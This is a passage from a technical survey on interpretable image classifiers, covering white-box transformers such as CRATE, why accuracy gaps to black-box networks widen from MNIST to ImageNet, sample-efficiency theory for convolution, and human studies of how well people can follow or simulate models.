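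Yu and colleagues had themselves measured Rᶜ and the share of nonzero entries on ImageNet. Averaged over 1,000 images, both fell from layer to layer in most cases, and more clearly after training than before, but the last layer had more nonzero entries. In the 2026 textbook *Principles and Practice of Deep Representation Learning* (Buchanan, Pai and colleagues), several of CRATE's creators still interpret transformers and other deep networks as optimisation algorithms that compress their input step by step.

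The two sets of findings can both be true. Yu and colleagues measured Rᶜ once per layer, after the attention step. Between measurements, the patches pass through both a sparse-coding step and an attention step, so Rᶜ could fall overall even if attention raises it. Hu and colleagues' combined measure also includes −R, so it can rise during training while Rᶜ and the number of nonzero entries fall. The evidence supports the claim that CRATE's layers together produce compressed, sparse features, but not the claim that its attention step is a gradient step on the coding rate.

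### Later versions

Wu, Ding and colleagues (2024), in *Token Statistics Transformer*, started from an upper limit on the coding rate that is easier to compute. It uses only the average square m_i of each projected feature over the patches in a group:

log det(I + cM) ≤ Σ_i log(1 + c·m_i)

Here M is the matrix of average products between features, m_i are its diagonal entries, and c depends on the precision. A gradient step on this limit multiplies feature i by c/(1 + c·m_i) and subtracts a small share of the result from the patch. This removes a larger fraction of weak features than of strong ones. No step compares pairs of patches, so the amount of computation grows in proportion to the number of patches rather than to its square. Wu and colleagues report accuracy comparable to that of standard transformers.

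The limit is exact only if the average product of any two different features is zero. Zhou and Yang (2026), in *Structured Token Statistics Transformer*, point out that one learned set of directions cannot guarantee this for every image. If c is 10 and two features each have an average square of 1, the limit is 3.5 bits whether or not the features are related, but the true rate is 2.7 bits if their average product is 0.9. Zhou and Yang therefore keep the average products within pairs of features. In a single training run on CIFAR-10, accuracy rose from 86.4 to 86.8 percent, which could be chance. They note that the 2024 network, like CRATE, uses an independent output matrix in practice. They also do not claim that their own stacked layers, each with different learned weights, lower one shared objective.

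Another line of work removes the sparse-coding dictionary. Bai, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Attention-Only White-Box Transformer via LeJEPA-Based Self-Supervised Pretraining*, moved the spreading term R(Z) into the training objective and derived layers from the other two terms. Their layer keeps the shrinking factor that CRATE dropped, although training can change its size. They trained several networks without labels and fitted a linear classifier to the resulting features:

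| Network | Weights | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| CRATE | 21.4 million | 89.2% | 63.6% |
| AoT, an attention-only design from 2025 | 14.4 million | 84.2% | 57.5% |
| Bai and colleagues' network | 14.4 million | 88.9% | 63.5% |

The new network nearly matches CRATE's accuracy with a third fewer weights. After pretraining on ImageNet and fine-tuning, it scored 95.3 percent on CIFAR-10 and 80.3 percent on CIFAR-100, about 0.8 points below CRATE on each. But ordinary transformers can also stay accurate when simplified this way. Bai and colleagues replaced every two-layer block in a small pretrained ViT with a step that only sets negative values to zero, then trained the simplified network with the help of another network's labels. Its CIFAR-10 accuracy stayed at about 93.6 percent with a third of the weights. The new network's accuracy without those blocks is therefore weak evidence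 for the compression theory.

### Knowing the objective and knowing the features

Even if every layer followed its formula exactly, a reader would know only that, for example, subspace 7 in layer 5 collects similar patches and compresses them, not whether those patches show fur, sky or the edge of a wheel. That depends on the learned matrices, which contain most of CRATE-Base's 22.8 million weights. Zhang and colleagues draw this distinction between generic and specific algorithmic interpretability. CRATE is also not simulatable, since working through one image by hand would take centuries.

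Yu and colleagues found that CRATE's learned subspaces were nearly perpendicular, as the theory assumes, and more so in later layers. This confirms the geometry of the subspaces but doesn't show what they detect. Chan and colleagues came closer to showing that for the ResNet-18 they had trained on rate reduction. They found the ten main directions of the features for "bird" and "ship" and displayed the pictures that matched each direction best. This gave varied groups of images within each class, but a person still has to guess what the pictures in a group have in common.

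CRATE's features also follow the outlines of objects better than a ViT's. Yang and colleagues applied MaskCut, a program that separates objects by grouping patches with similar features, to networks trained only to classify images. On COCO, a collection of everyday scenes, they scored the outlines by average precision, which is 100 for a perfect match with the outlines people drew. ViT-Base scored 0.4, CRATE-Base 1.0 and CRATE-α-Large 1.4. CRATE's relative advantage is large, but all three scores are very low. Even a good outline would show only that the network gives the object's patches similar features, not which properties of the object it uses to choose the label.

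Zhou, Bi and colleagues (2026), in *On the Limits of Maximal Coding Rate Reduction for Out-of-Distribution Generalisation*, showed how little can be learned about those properties from the objective. They trained a ResNet-18 with rate reduction to tell waterbirds from landbirds, using pictures in which 95 percent of the birds had the matching background. On test pictures with the opposite background, it correctly classified 57 percent of the landbirds and 11 percent of the waterbirds, so it had evidently learned to rely on the background. Networks trained in the usual way can learn similar shortcuts, so this weakness is not specific to rate reduction.

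They also proved that the problem can persist even when the objective is maximized. In a simple model with two classes, one feature always identifies the class, while another, such as the background, does so only in the training data. A network that uses only the second feature can reach the maximum rate reduction and still get every label wrong when the backgrounds are swapped.

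## Why does the gap widen from MNIST to ImageNet?

The table gives the accuracy of each main kind of model on MNIST, CIFAR-10 and ImageNet. The last row shows the black-box references, which used no outside data.

| Model | What is transparent | Extra data or hand-built inputs | MNIST | CIFAR-10 | ImageNet, top-1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear classifier | every step | none | 92.6% | 39.5% | – |
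| Single oblique tree | every step | none | 96.2% | – | – |
| Random forest | every step | none | 96.8% | 50.2% | – |
| Deep forest | every step | none | 99.3% | 69.0% | – |
| Convolutional Tsetlin machine | every step | none | 99.1% | 75.4% | – |
| Convolutional gate network | every step | possibly added feature detectors on CIFAR-10 | 99.0% | 86.3% | – |
| Scattering, linear classifier | every step | hand-built filters | 99.2% | 72.3% | 27.0% |
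| Fisher vectors, linear classifier | edge descriptors, final sum | hand-built features | – | – | 54.3% |
| BagNet | sum of patch scores | possibly ImageNet pretraining on CIFAR-10 | – | 85.4% | 67% |
| Neural-backed tree | last stage | none | – | 97.6% | 76.6% |
| CRATE | goal behind each layer's form | ImageNet-21K for the second ImageNet score | – | 86.7% | 71.3%, 85.1% |
| Black-box reference | nothing | none | 99.91% | 97% | 86.0% |

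Apart from the black-box references, only scattering has all three scores. The neural-backed tree beats the CIFAR-10 reference because that reference dates from 2017, and the tree's backbone also scored 97.6 percent.

### Percentage points and error ratios

Besides the accuracy gap in percentage points, the next table gives each model's error rate divided by the reference's:

| Model | MNIST | CIFAR-10 | ImageNet |
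|---|---|---|---|
| Linear classifier | 7.3 points, 82 times the errors | 57.5 points, 20 times | – |
| Random forest | 3.1 points, 36 times | 46.8 points, 17 times | – |
| Convolutional Tsetlin machine | 0.8 points, 10 times | 21.6 points, 8 times | – |
| Scattering, linear classifier | 0.7 points, 9 times | 24.7 points, 9 times | 59.0 points, 5 times |
| Blind guessing | 89.9 points, 1,000 times | 87.0 points, 30 times | 85.9 points, 7 times |

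The gap is smallest on MNIST when measured in percentage points, but for most of these models it is largest there when measured as a ratio of errors. Scattering would misread about 8,000 digits in a million, and the best convolutional networks about 900. That is a difference of 0.7 points, but a company that has to correct every misread digit by hand would have about nine times as much work with scattering.

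The ratio is a poor guide to whether the gap widens, though. On MNIST, the reference made only nine mistakes. If it had made 18, every MNIST ratio would halve, while the gaps in percentage points would shrink by only 0.09. The maximum possible ratio also falls as the reference gets worse. On ImageNet, blind guessing makes only seven times as many errors as the reference, so no transparent model's ratio could be much higher than seven.

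A fairer measure is how much of the distance between guessing and the reference's accuracy a model covers. Scattering covers 99 percent of it on MNIST, 72 percent on CIFAR-10 and 31 percent on ImageNet, so the gap still widens by this measure.

### Image size and number of classes

What the images show must contribute more to the widening between MNIST and CIFAR-10 than image size or the number of classes. Those two factors cannot explain much of it, because both datasets have ten classes and their images are 28 and 32 pixels wide. Fashion-MNIST has exactly the same format as MNIST, yet the convolutional Tsetlin machine's gap is 6.1 points on Fashion-MNIST and 0.8 on MNIST.

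*The Intrinsic Dimension of Images and Its Impact on Learning* (2021) tested image size separately, using generated images that could vary in only a fixed number of independent ways, called their intrinsic dimension. Enlarging the images from 16 to as much as 256 pixels across by copying pixels had little or no effect on how many training examples a classifier needed, but raising their intrinsic dimension increased that number.

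Enlarging an image by copying its pixels adds no information, but larger photographs show more detail, which helps classification. In *Scaling Laws in Patchification*, Wang, Yu and colleagues (2025) trained one network design on ImageNet at three image sizes. Its accuracy was 80.9 percent with images 64 pixels wide, 82.4 percent at 128 and 84.6 percent at 224. Some transparent models need a lot of computation to train on large images, but size alone does not make an image harder to classify.

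Having more classes also widens the gap, because it magnifies small differences in skill between classifiers. Suppose each wrong class independently has a 1-in-1,000 chance of outscoring the right one. With ten classes, the classifier is right 0.999⁹ = 99.1 percent of the time. With 1,000 classes, it is right 0.999⁹⁹⁹ = 36.8 percent of the time. For a better classifier, with a chance of 1 in 10,000, the figures are 99.9 and 90.5 percent. The gap between the two classifiers grows from less than one percentage point to 54, even though each one's chance of error per wrong class stays the same.

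In practice, the gap grows with the number of classes, even though real classes are not independent. BagNet-33 trails ResNet-50 by 2.4 points on ten ImageNet classes and by about 9 points on all thousand, though those ten are unusually easy to tell apart.

When two models are equally skilled, a harder task doesn't widen the gap between them. Brändle and colleagues combined images of letters, digits, Japanese characters and clothing into one dataset and raised the number of classes from 2 to 67. The accuracy of their randomly wired gate network, at its best temperature, fell from 99.3 to 83.4 percent. An opaque, fully connected network fell from 99.6 to 83.5 percent, so the gap stayed close to zero.

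### Position, pose and background

MNIST's makers centred every digit, which protects a linear classifier from shifts that would misalign the digits with its templates. Objects in ImageNet photographs can be anywhere. In *Scaling MLPs*, Bachmann, Anagnostidis and Hofmann (2023) looked for the effect of this variation in position on fully connected networks, where every first-layer unit has its own weight for every pixel. They averaged the predictions of a network pretrained on a larger collection over 100 random crops of each test image. Accuracy rose from 43.3 to 51.5 percent on ImageNet, but only from 94.2 to 95.5 percent on CIFAR-10, where objects are usually in the middle.

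They concluded that such networks struggle to locate the object. Two results weaken the evidence for this. The crops removed 22 percent of the errors on CIFAR-10 but only 14 percent on ImageNet, and averaging also helps networks that handle position well. AlexNet, for example, gained 1.5 points from averaging over ten views of each image.

Neuroscientists have controlled the variation more directly. In *Why is Real-World Visual Object Recognition Hard?*, Pinto, Cox and DiCarlo (2008) tested a simple model of V1, the first visual area of the cortex, which responds mainly to edges. Such a model should be bad at recognising objects, but it beat the best systems of the time on a standard set of natural photographs. Photographs that look varied to people can therefore make an easy test. Pinto and his co-authors then designed a test that better covers real variation in objects.

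*Feedforward object-vision models only tolerate small image variations compared to human* reports that recognition models from before deep learning did poorly compared with people when objects varied a lot. Past a certain amount of variation, pictures of the same category no longer lay close together in the models' feature space, so a simple classifier had little chance of separating the categories.

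Backgrounds add pixels that are irrelevant to the object. *The Data Efficiency of Deep Learning Is Degraded by Unnecessary Input Dimensions* (D'Amario, Srivastava and colleagues, 2022) found that deep networks need more training examples when their inputs include irrelevant material. Backgrounds may hurt transparent models even more, since a pixel tree or linear classifier cannot first find the object and ignore the rest.

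The datasets also have fewer training images per class as the variation grows, from about 6,000 on MNIST to about 1,280 on ImageNet.

### Combining parts

No published experiment seems to vary how much a task requires combining parts of an image while keeping everything else the same. Researchers have instead removed a network's ability to combine them, which lowers BagNet's accuracy by about 9 points.

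In *An Image is Worth More Than 16x16 Patches*, Nguyen, Assran and colleagues (2024) left out a vision transformer's position codes, so the network could compare what different patches showed but had no direct information about where they were. Top-1 accuracy on ImageNet fell only from 82.8 to 81.2 percent. The network may have recovered some of the layout from edges that continue across neighbouring patches, but the result suggests that the overall arrangement of patches matters little for ImageNet labels.

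Structure within the patches matters far more. In another test, Nguyen's team swapped the same pairs of pixels in every image before cutting it into patches. Swapping 10,000 pairs, about 40 percent of the pixels, lowered accuracy to 80.5 percent. Swapping 25,000 pairs, almost every pixel, lowered it to 57.6 percent. The swaps could be undone, so no information was lost, but a patch no longer contained neighbouring pixels.

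An accurate classifier therefore has to combine neighbouring pixels into useful local patterns, then combine evidence from those patterns. Fixed filters partly handle the first step. In the scattering experiments, learning how to mix the filters' outputs raised ImageNet accuracy from 27.0 to 70.3 percent without changing the filters, so the transparent version's main weakness seems to be its lack of learned combinations.

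### How much of the gap is due to transparency?

A transparent model usually differs from a convolutional network in two ways: people can read it, and it lacks some of the network's built-in assumptions about images. Opaque networks without those assumptions help to separate the effects of these two differences. The table compares an ordinary ResNet-18 with fully connected networks and with transformers that treat every pixel as a separate input.

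| Opaque network | Training data | CIFAR-10 | ImageNet, top-1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fully connected, no augmentation (Bachmann and colleagues) | the dataset's own | 58.1% | 8.7% |
| Fully connected, with augmentation (Bachmann and colleagues) | the dataset's own | 75.4% | 31.7% |
| Fully connected, pretrained, 100 crops (Bachmann and colleagues) | plus ImageNet-21K | 95.5% | 51.5% |
| Single-pixel transformer, reduced images (Nguyen and colleagues) | the dataset's own | – | 76.9% |
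| Single-pixel transformer, 64-pixel images (Wang and colleagues) | the dataset's own | – | 81.3% |
| Single-pixel network, 224-pixel images (Wang and colleagues) | the dataset's own | – | 84.6% |
| ResNet-18 (Bachmann and colleagues) | the dataset's own | 93.2% | 69.7% |

An opaque network can still be inaccurate. With augmentation, the fully connected network reached 75.4 percent on CIFAR-10, the same as the best single Tsetlin machine. On ImageNet it reached 31.7 percent, 23 points below Fisher vectors. The fully connected networks took images only 64 pixels wide, while ResNet-18 took them at their original size. This explains little of the difference in accuracy, because an early convolutional network scored 67.7 percent on 64-pixel ImageNet.

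Gate networks allow a closer comparison because they exist with and without convolution. On CIFAR-10, randomly wired gates reached 62 percent, close to a fully connected network without augmentation, and convolutional gates reached 86.3 percent. Convolution therefore added 24 points to the transparent model. The convolutional gates were still 7 points behind ResNet-18, a rough estimate of how much the restriction to logic gates lowers accuracy on CIFAR-10. This estimate may be too low if the gate network did receive added feature detectors. Nobody has published a competitive ImageNet score for gate networks, so the same comparison isn't possible there.

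Single-pixel transformers show that an image classifier does not need built-in information about which pixels are neighbours, though fully connected networks might suggest that it does. These transformers turn each pixel's three colour values into a vector, add a learned code for its position and use attention to compare all the pixels. The version by Nguyen and colleagues, whose design does not specify which pixels are adjacent, reached 86.4 percent on CIFAR-100 using only that dataset's images, or 87.7 percent after first learning to fill in hidden parts of them. The ResNet-18 of Bachmann and colleagues, also trained from scratch, scored 75.6 percent. Nguyen's team did not report a CIFAR-10 score.

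Wang and colleagues extended the idea to full-size, 50,176-pixel ImageNet pictures. Attention compares every pair of inputs, so they switched to a network that reads the pixels as one long sequence, with computation that grows only in proportion to the number of pixels. It reached 84.6 percent accuracy, 1.4 points below the black-box reference and 2 points above the same network with 16-pixel patches. Reading the pixels in sequence may preserve some information about neighbours, so the single-pixel transformer, which reached 81.3 percent on smaller images, is the cleaner test of learning without that information. Training on so many separate inputs was still difficult in 2026, according to *Pixel-Level Transformers in Remote Sensing* (2026).

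Single-pixel transformers still make one assumption that fully connected networks don't, because they process every pixel with the same weights. Nguyen and colleagues think this sharing explains both why their transformers succeed and why shuffling pixels between patches does so much damage. After shuffling, each patch contains a different jumble of pixels, so the same weights can't detect the same pattern in every patch.

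In *Weight-Space Programming Doesn't Need Transformers* (2026), the language model Claude Opus 5.5 wrote the weights of small classifier networks directly. Five of the eight designs had readable parts, such as named colour and edge filters. On CIFAR-10 pixels, the written networks reached 21 to 28 percent accuracy, while the same designs reached 49 to 71 percent when trained by gradient descent on 45,000 labelled images. Written classifiers reached about 96 percent when their inputs were features from DINOv2, a pretrained transformer, instead of pixels. Knowing what a frog looks like is evidently not enough to write an accurate rule for recognising one from pixels, even in a readable format.

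Extra data can partly replace assumptions about images. Pretraining on about 12 million pictures raised the fully connected network's accuracy on CIFAR-10 from 75.4 to 95.5 percent, close to the convolutional reference, but raised its accuracy on ImageNet only to 51.5 percent. Bachmann and colleagues also estimated that, to make the best use of 100 times the computation, a fully connected network should have about 5 times as many weights and train on about 20 times as many images. Earlier work on transformers had found that both should grow about tenfold.

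None of the fully transparent pixel models in the first table was pretrained this way, so part of their gap to pretrained networks comes from training data rather than transparency.

### Why some learners need more examples

Learning theory offers an explanation for this hunger for data. Ng (2004), in *Feature selection, L1 vs. L2 regularization, and rotational invariance*, studied learners that are indifferent to rotations of pixel space. Such a rotation doesn't turn the picture on its side. It replaces each pixel with a weighted mixture of all the pixels, chosen so that the distances between pictures stay the same. In a picture with two pixels, a 45-degree rotation turns (1, 0) into (0.71, 0.71). A learner L is indifferent if, for every training set S, rotation M and new picture x,

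L[S](x) = L[MS](Mx)

where MS is the training set with every picture rotated. A rotated photograph would usually look like noise to a person, but this learner would classify it just as well as the original. It therefore makes no use of the fact that its inputs form a picture.

Ng proved that for every such learner, there is some problem where the label depends only on whether one of the n inputs exceeds a threshold, yet the number of training examples needed grows at least in proportion to n. For logistic regression with an L1 penalty, the number needed grows only with the logarithm of n. In Ng's experiment with 100 training examples and up to 1,000 inputs, of which one was relevant, the L1 version kept a low error. With a penalty on squared weights, the error approached 50 percent, the same as guessing.

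The theorem covers support vector machines with most kernels, and neural networks trained by ordinary gradient descent from starting weights with no preferred direction. It doesn't cover trees that test single pixels or linear classifiers with an L1 penalty. These are still inaccurate on photographs because they have an advantage only when a few fixed inputs determine the label, and no small, fixed set of pixels determines whether a photograph shows a cat.

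Li, Zhang and Arora (2020), in *Why Are Convolutional Nets More Sample-Efficient than Fully-Connected Nets?*, applied the idea to convolution. Their simplest case uses images with d pixels, all zero except one, which is +1 or −1 and is equally likely to be in any position. The label is the sign of that pixel.

A learner unaffected by rotations can relate a new picture to the training pictures only through dot products, the sums of products of matching pixels, because a rotation leaves those unchanged. Suppose d is 4 and the only training picture is (1, 0, 0, 0), labelled +1. The new pictures (0, 0, 1, 0) and (0, 0, −1, 0) have opposite labels, but both have a dot product of zero with the training picture, so the learner has to treat them alike. On average it gets half of such pictures wrong. With fewer than d/2 training examples, at least half of all new pictures have their non-zero pixel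 in a position that no training picture covered, so the error is at least 25 percent. For pictures with 3,072 numbers, as in CIFAR-10, the learner would need at least 1,536 examples to do better.

A convolutional network can use one shared weight w and compute w times the sum of the pixels. One training picture is enough to make w positive, and the network then classifies every picture correctly. A linear classifier could represent the same rule by giving every pixel the same weight, but it is limited by how it learns, because gradient descent changes only the weights of pixels that were non-zero in training and leaves the others at their random starting values.

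Li and colleagues prove a larger separation in their main theorem. Each picture is a list of random numbers, labelled by whether the first half has a larger sum of squares than the second. Learners unaffected by rotations need at least on the order of d² examples, while a suitable two-layer convolutional network needs a number that doesn't depend on d. The theorem assumes independent, normally distributed inputs, and its label has little to do with recognising objects. Fully connected networks also had more difficulty with a similar label on CIFAR-10 photographs, which was whether the red channel is stronger than the green one.

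Some training methods, such as the widely used Adam, adjust each weight separately and are affected by rotations but not by the order of the pixels. The team tested this kind of learner on a row of d pixels with two white ones, which are either adjacent or have one black pixel between them. The learner needs at least d/10 examples, or 308 when d is 3,072, to tell the two cases apart with an error of 25 percent. Nine examples are enough for a convolutional network to learn the rule perfectly with 99 percent probability. The same lower bound should apply to random forests, the original Tsetlin machine and randomly wired gate networks, since none of them uses the order of the pixels.

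Lahoti, Karp and colleagues (2024), in *Role of Locality and Weight Sharing in Image-Based Tasks*, objected that the d² theorem depends on interactions between two halves of the input, whereas objects in photographs move around against a background. In their task, a picture has k patches of d numbers each. One randomly chosen patch contains a fixed pattern or its negative, with noise added everywhere, and the label says which of the two it is. The table leaves out constants, logarithms and the effect of the noise level:

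| Network | Examples needed | With k = 100 and d = 100 |
|---|---|---|
| Fully connected | at least k²d | 1,000,000 |
| Local filters, different in each patch | between kd and k(k + d) | 10,000 to 20,000 |
| Local filters, shared by all patches | at most k + d | 200 |

A fully connected network has to learn which inputs belong to each patch, then learn the pattern separately in every patch. Local filters make the first step unnecessary, and sharing those filters across patches removes the need to relearn the pattern. Sharing helps because the pattern can appear in different places. In *Computational Separation Between Convolutional and Fully-Connected Networks* (2020), where the label depends on neighbouring inputs in one fixed place, networks with separate local filters do as well as convolutional ones.

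These results are consistent with a small gap on centred digits and a larger one on photographs, at least for models that learn each position separately. They do not explain why convolutional Tsetlin machines, which apply the same clauses at every position, are 22 points behind on CIFAR-10.

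## Can a person follow a classifier that works on pixels?

A transparent classifier may be worth some loss of accuracy if people can follow what it does. One measure of this is how much they would have to read and calculate. A linear classifier has 7,850 weights and constants on MNIST, 30,730 on CIFAR-10 and about 150.5 million on ImageNet at 224 by 224 pixels in colour. In the table, each multiplication, comparison, clause check or gate is assumed to take five seconds.

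| Model | Accuracy | Size | Steps for one image | Time by hand |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear, MNIST | about 92% | 7,850 parameters | 7,840 | 11 hours |
| Linear, CIFAR-10 | about 40% | 30,730 parameters | 30,720 | 43 hours |
| Linear, ImageNet | – | 150.5 million parameters | 150.5 million | 24 years |
| Single-pixel tree, MNIST | 88.0% | about 900 tests | up to 19 | 1.5 minutes |
| Oblique tree of depth 8, MNIST | 96.2% | up to 200,000 weights | up to 6,272 | 9 hours |
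| Random forest, MNIST | 96.8% | 2,000 trees | about 40,000 | 2 days |
| Convolutional Tsetlin machine, MNIST | 98.5% | 2,500 clauses | about 900,000 | 52 days |
| Gate network with learned wiring, MNIST | 98.5% | 8,000 gates | 8,000 | 11 hours |
| Convolutional gate network, CIFAR-10 | 86.3% | 61 million gates | at least 61 million | 10 years |

The single-pixel tree is the only one of these models that a person could work through in minutes, and it is also the least accurate on MNIST.

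### Working through a prediction by hand

Lipton points out that a small neural network can be easier to simulate than a large linear model, and this holds even when both receive the same pixels. A network with five hidden units between MNIST's 784 pixels and its ten classes has 3,985 parameters, about half as many as the linear classifier. If the linear classifier is simulatable because each of its steps is simple arithmetic, then so is this network.

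Lipton concedes that what counts as "reasonable time" for a person to simulate a model is subjective, but he thinks the limits of human thinking keep the disagreement within a few orders of magnitude. The single-pixel tree and the linear classifier for ImageNet are almost seven orders of magnitude apart.

Even the single-pixel tree is easy to follow only for one image at a time. It has about 900 leaves for ten digits, so on average roughly 90 paths lead to each digit. To know which images the tree labels as a 3, a person would have to read every path that ends in that label.

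Experiments suggest that people struggle with much smaller models. In *Assessing the Local Interpretability of Machine Learning Models*, Slack, Friedler and colleagues (2019) asked 1,000 people to work through a decision tree, a logistic regression and a small neural network, each with two to five inputs. The logistic regression was a linear classifier with two classes, and a form guided participants through each multiplication. The researchers then changed one input slightly and asked for the new answer without giving space to redo the calculation. These are the shares of correct answers among the 930 people who passed an attention check and said they had tried their best:

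| Model | Original input | Changed input | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Decision tree | 77% | 77% | 64% |
| Logistic regression | 64% | 62% | 46% |
| Neural network | 60% | 54% | 36% |
| Guessing | 50% | 50% | 25% |

More than a third of participants got the logistic regression wrong, even though it had at most five inputs. Participants were also less accurate on trees that required more operations. Slack and colleagues suggest that people may be unable to follow models with more than about 100 operations, although the only models of that size in the study were neural networks. They counted about three operations per level of a tree, so a 19-level pixel tree would need about 60 and might be manageable, but a linear classifier for MNIST would need far more than 100.

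Even eight visible weights can be too many for a person to follow. Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues (2018), in *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability*, ran four experiments in which 3,800 people estimated apartment prices with help from a linear model. The model used either two features or eight, and participants saw either its weights or only its predictions. In the first two experiments, people who saw two weights were the best at guessing the model's predictions, while those who saw eight were the worst, behind even people who saw no weights.

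Seeing the weights also made one large mistake harder to correct. The model added $350,000 for every bathroom, so it greatly overvalued a one-bedroom apartment with three bathrooms. People who saw the weights stayed closer to this prediction than people who didn't. The difference almost disappeared when the researchers pointed out the odd layout, which suggests the weights had distracted people from it.

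### What a computer can check

A computer can easily handle 7,850 weights, so a program may be able to answer questions about a model that nobody can follow by hand. *Model Interpretability through the Lens of Computational Complexity* (Barceló, Monet and colleagues, 2020) compares how hard such questions are for different models. Its classifiers take inputs of 0 or 1, like black-and-white pixels, and output yes or no. In the table, "easy" means the computing time grows at most as a fixed power of the model's size. "Hard" means no known method achieves this in every case, and most computer scientists believe none exists.

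| Question about one picture | Decision tree | Linear model | Neural network |
|---|---|---|---|
| Can changing at most k pixels change the answer? | easy | easy | hard |
| Do these particular pixels guarantee the answer, whatever the others are? | easy | easy | hard |
| Is there any set of at most k pixels that guarantees it? | hard | easy | harder still |
| If some pixels are fixed, how many ways of filling in the rest give "yes"? | easy | hard | hard |

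The first three questions are easy to answer for a linear model because each pixel has a separate effect on the score. Suppose four pixels have weights 4, 3, −2 and 1, the constant is −3, and the answer is "yes" when the score is at least 0. The picture (1, 1, 0, 1) scores 4 + 3 + 1 − 3 = 5. Flipping the pixels would lower the score by 4, 3, 2 and 1 respectively. Flipping the first leaves a score of 1, and flipping the second as well brings it to −2, so changing the answer takes at least two flips. The first two pixels also guarantee the answer, because the score is still 4 + 3 − 2 − 3 = 2 when the other two take their worst values.

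For a tree, a program can find the smallest change that alters the answer by visiting each leaf with the other answer and counting the tests on its path that the picture fails. The smallest set of pixels that guarantees the answer is harder to find. The pixels on the picture's own path always guarantee it, but a smaller set might include pixels from elsewhere in the tree. *Unifying Formal Explanations* (2026) notes that a program can quickly find a set that would lose the guarantee if any pixel were removed, though a different set may be smaller.

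Gate networks are hard to analyse in some of the same ways as neural networks, even though anyone can read each gate. Barceló and colleagues showed that a neural network can copy any logic circuit. For example, it can copy an AND gate with max(0, a + b − 1), which is 1 only if a and b are both 1. The counting question is already hard for logical formulas, and they used the copying result to prove that it is also hard for neural networks. These results describe the worst case, so a particular circuit may be easier to analyse.

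Barceló and colleagues don't claim that this is the right definition of interpretability. *Local vs. Global Interpretability* (2024), which extends their approach, counts a model as interpretable if a computer can find explanations for it efficiently. A two-class linear model for full-size ImageNet pictures would pass that test, since a program can sort its 150,528 weights in a fraction of a second. But the smallest set of pixel values that guarantees a picture's label, however the other pixels change, might contain 20,000 values. A reader wouldn't learn from that list what made the picture look like a truck.

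### A rule for a loop

Decomposability requires each part of a model to have a meaning that a person can state. A rule about pixels can be short and exact and still fail to describe anything in the picture. Take a rule for the small loop of a 6 or a 9, in a picture five pixels wide and five high. The rule requires the centre pixel, in row 3 and column 3, to be dark and its eight neighbours to be bright. It matches a loop in the middle of the picture, but not the same loop moved one pixel to the right:

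| Pixels | The rule requires | Loop in the middle | Loop moved right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Column 2, rows 2, 3 and 4 | bright | bright | dark |
| Column 3, rows 2 and 4 | bright | bright | bright |
| Column 3, row 3 | dark | dark | bright |
| Column 4, rows 2 and 4 | bright | bright | bright |
| Column 4, row 3 | bright | bright | dark |

After the shift, five of the nine conditions fail. The pixel in row 3, column 3 was the hole in the first picture but is part of the stroke in the second. The rule also matches things that are not loops, such as a solid bright block with one dark speck in the middle. If someone draws the rule as a picture, as researchers do with Tsetlin clauses, it looks like a loop, so a reader may wrongly conclude that it detects loops in general.

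A convolutional Tsetlin machine tries the rule at every position, so it can find a loop that has shifted but not one of a different size. A 28-by-28 image has 676 positions for this loop. Covering every rectangular outline between 3 and 20 pixels wide and high, at every position, would take 99,225 versions of the rule. Even these would not describe handwritten loops accurately, because handwritten loops are not rectangles.

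A person would describe a loop as a dark area that ink completely surrounds. A program can find such areas by starting at the edge of the picture and spreading through neighbouring dark pixels. Any dark pixel it can't reach is inside a loop, whatever the loop's size or position. This procedure is exact and easy to understand, but it is a hand-built feature. It also misses the loop in a 0 whose outline has a one-pixel gap, though people would still read the digit correctly.

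The weights of a linear classifier are also difficult to interpret because each depends on which other features the model includes. In Lipton's example, vaccination may have a positive or negative weight in a model of flu risk, depending on whether the model also includes old age. In an image, hundreds of related pixels affect one another's weights in this way.

### Tests with image classifiers

We found no study that tests people on rules or trees over raw pixels. The closest evidence comes from models that use a deep network to compare or score parts of a picture and then combine the results in a way people can read.

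*HIVE* (Kim, Meister and colleagues, 2021) reports 19 studies of four explanation methods, with 950 participants recruited online. One method, ProtoTree, is a decision tree whose tests check whether a picture contains something similar to a stored image patch. The full tree for 200 bird species had 511 tests, of which up to ten were used for each picture. This overwhelmed people in a pilot study, so the researchers asked participants to make only the last two decisions, which led to one of four species. When the model was right, participants chose the correct species 33.8 percent of the time, compared with 25 percent for guessing.

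Participants answered 86.5 percent of questions about a simple example tree correctly, so the tree structure was not what confused them. The difficulty was in the individual tests, since people's ratings of how similar two patches were had almost no correlation with the model's scores (0.06). A readable tree is little use if people can't judge the result of each test. With pixel tests, anyone can check whether a pixel is bright, but few could say why it matters.

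Kim and colleagues also tested BagNet. Participants saw its heatmaps for four unnamed bird species and tried to identify the species the model had chosen. This only required finding the map with the most evidence, but they succeeded 50.4 percent of the time when the model was right and 30.0 percent when it was wrong. The maps for the leading species probably looked too similar to tell apart. In another task, participants saw one prediction with its heatmap and judged whether the prediction was correct. They accepted 75.6 percent of BagNet's correct predictions and 57.6 percent of its wrong ones.

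Participants still valued explanations. On average, they said they would switch to a model without explanations only if it were 6.2 percentage points more accurate in low-risk uses, or 10.9 points in high-risk ones. However, their performance on the tasks suggests that the explanations helped them less than they thought.

Critics object that *HIVE* changed the models' explanations before testing them. *On the Interpretability of Part-Prototype Based Classifiers* (2023) points out that *HIVE* hid the similarity scores and grouped the patches by class, which is not how many of these models work. Colin, Fel and colleagues (2021) argue in *What I Cannot Predict, I Do Not Understand* that complexity is an important property of an explanation, so simplifying some methods for the participants makes the comparison unfair. Simplification probably made ProtoTree look easier to follow than it is.

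Colin and colleagues tested instead whether people could learn a classifier's habits. Their 1,150 participants studied pictures with the model's predictions, and most also saw heatmaps. They then predicted its answers for new pictures without any heatmaps. There were three tasks, each with two classes:

| Task | Without heatmaps | With the best heatmap method |
|---|---|---|
| Huskies and wolves, with a model that relied on the background | 62.9% | 84.1% |
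| Leaves from two plant families | 78.6% | 86.3% |
| Kit foxes and red foxes from ImageNet | 58.8% | 62.6% |

The scores come from the last of three rounds. Heatmaps clearly helped in the first two tasks, but no method had a significant effect in the fox task. Colin and colleagues think this is because heatmaps show which part of an image influences the model, but not which feature of that part matters. If two species differ in ear shape, a bright spot on the ear doesn't show which shape counts as evidence. They also say that a full list of a classifier's parameters would be a perfectly faithful explanation but too complex for anyone to understand. Most fully transparent pixel models have this problem.

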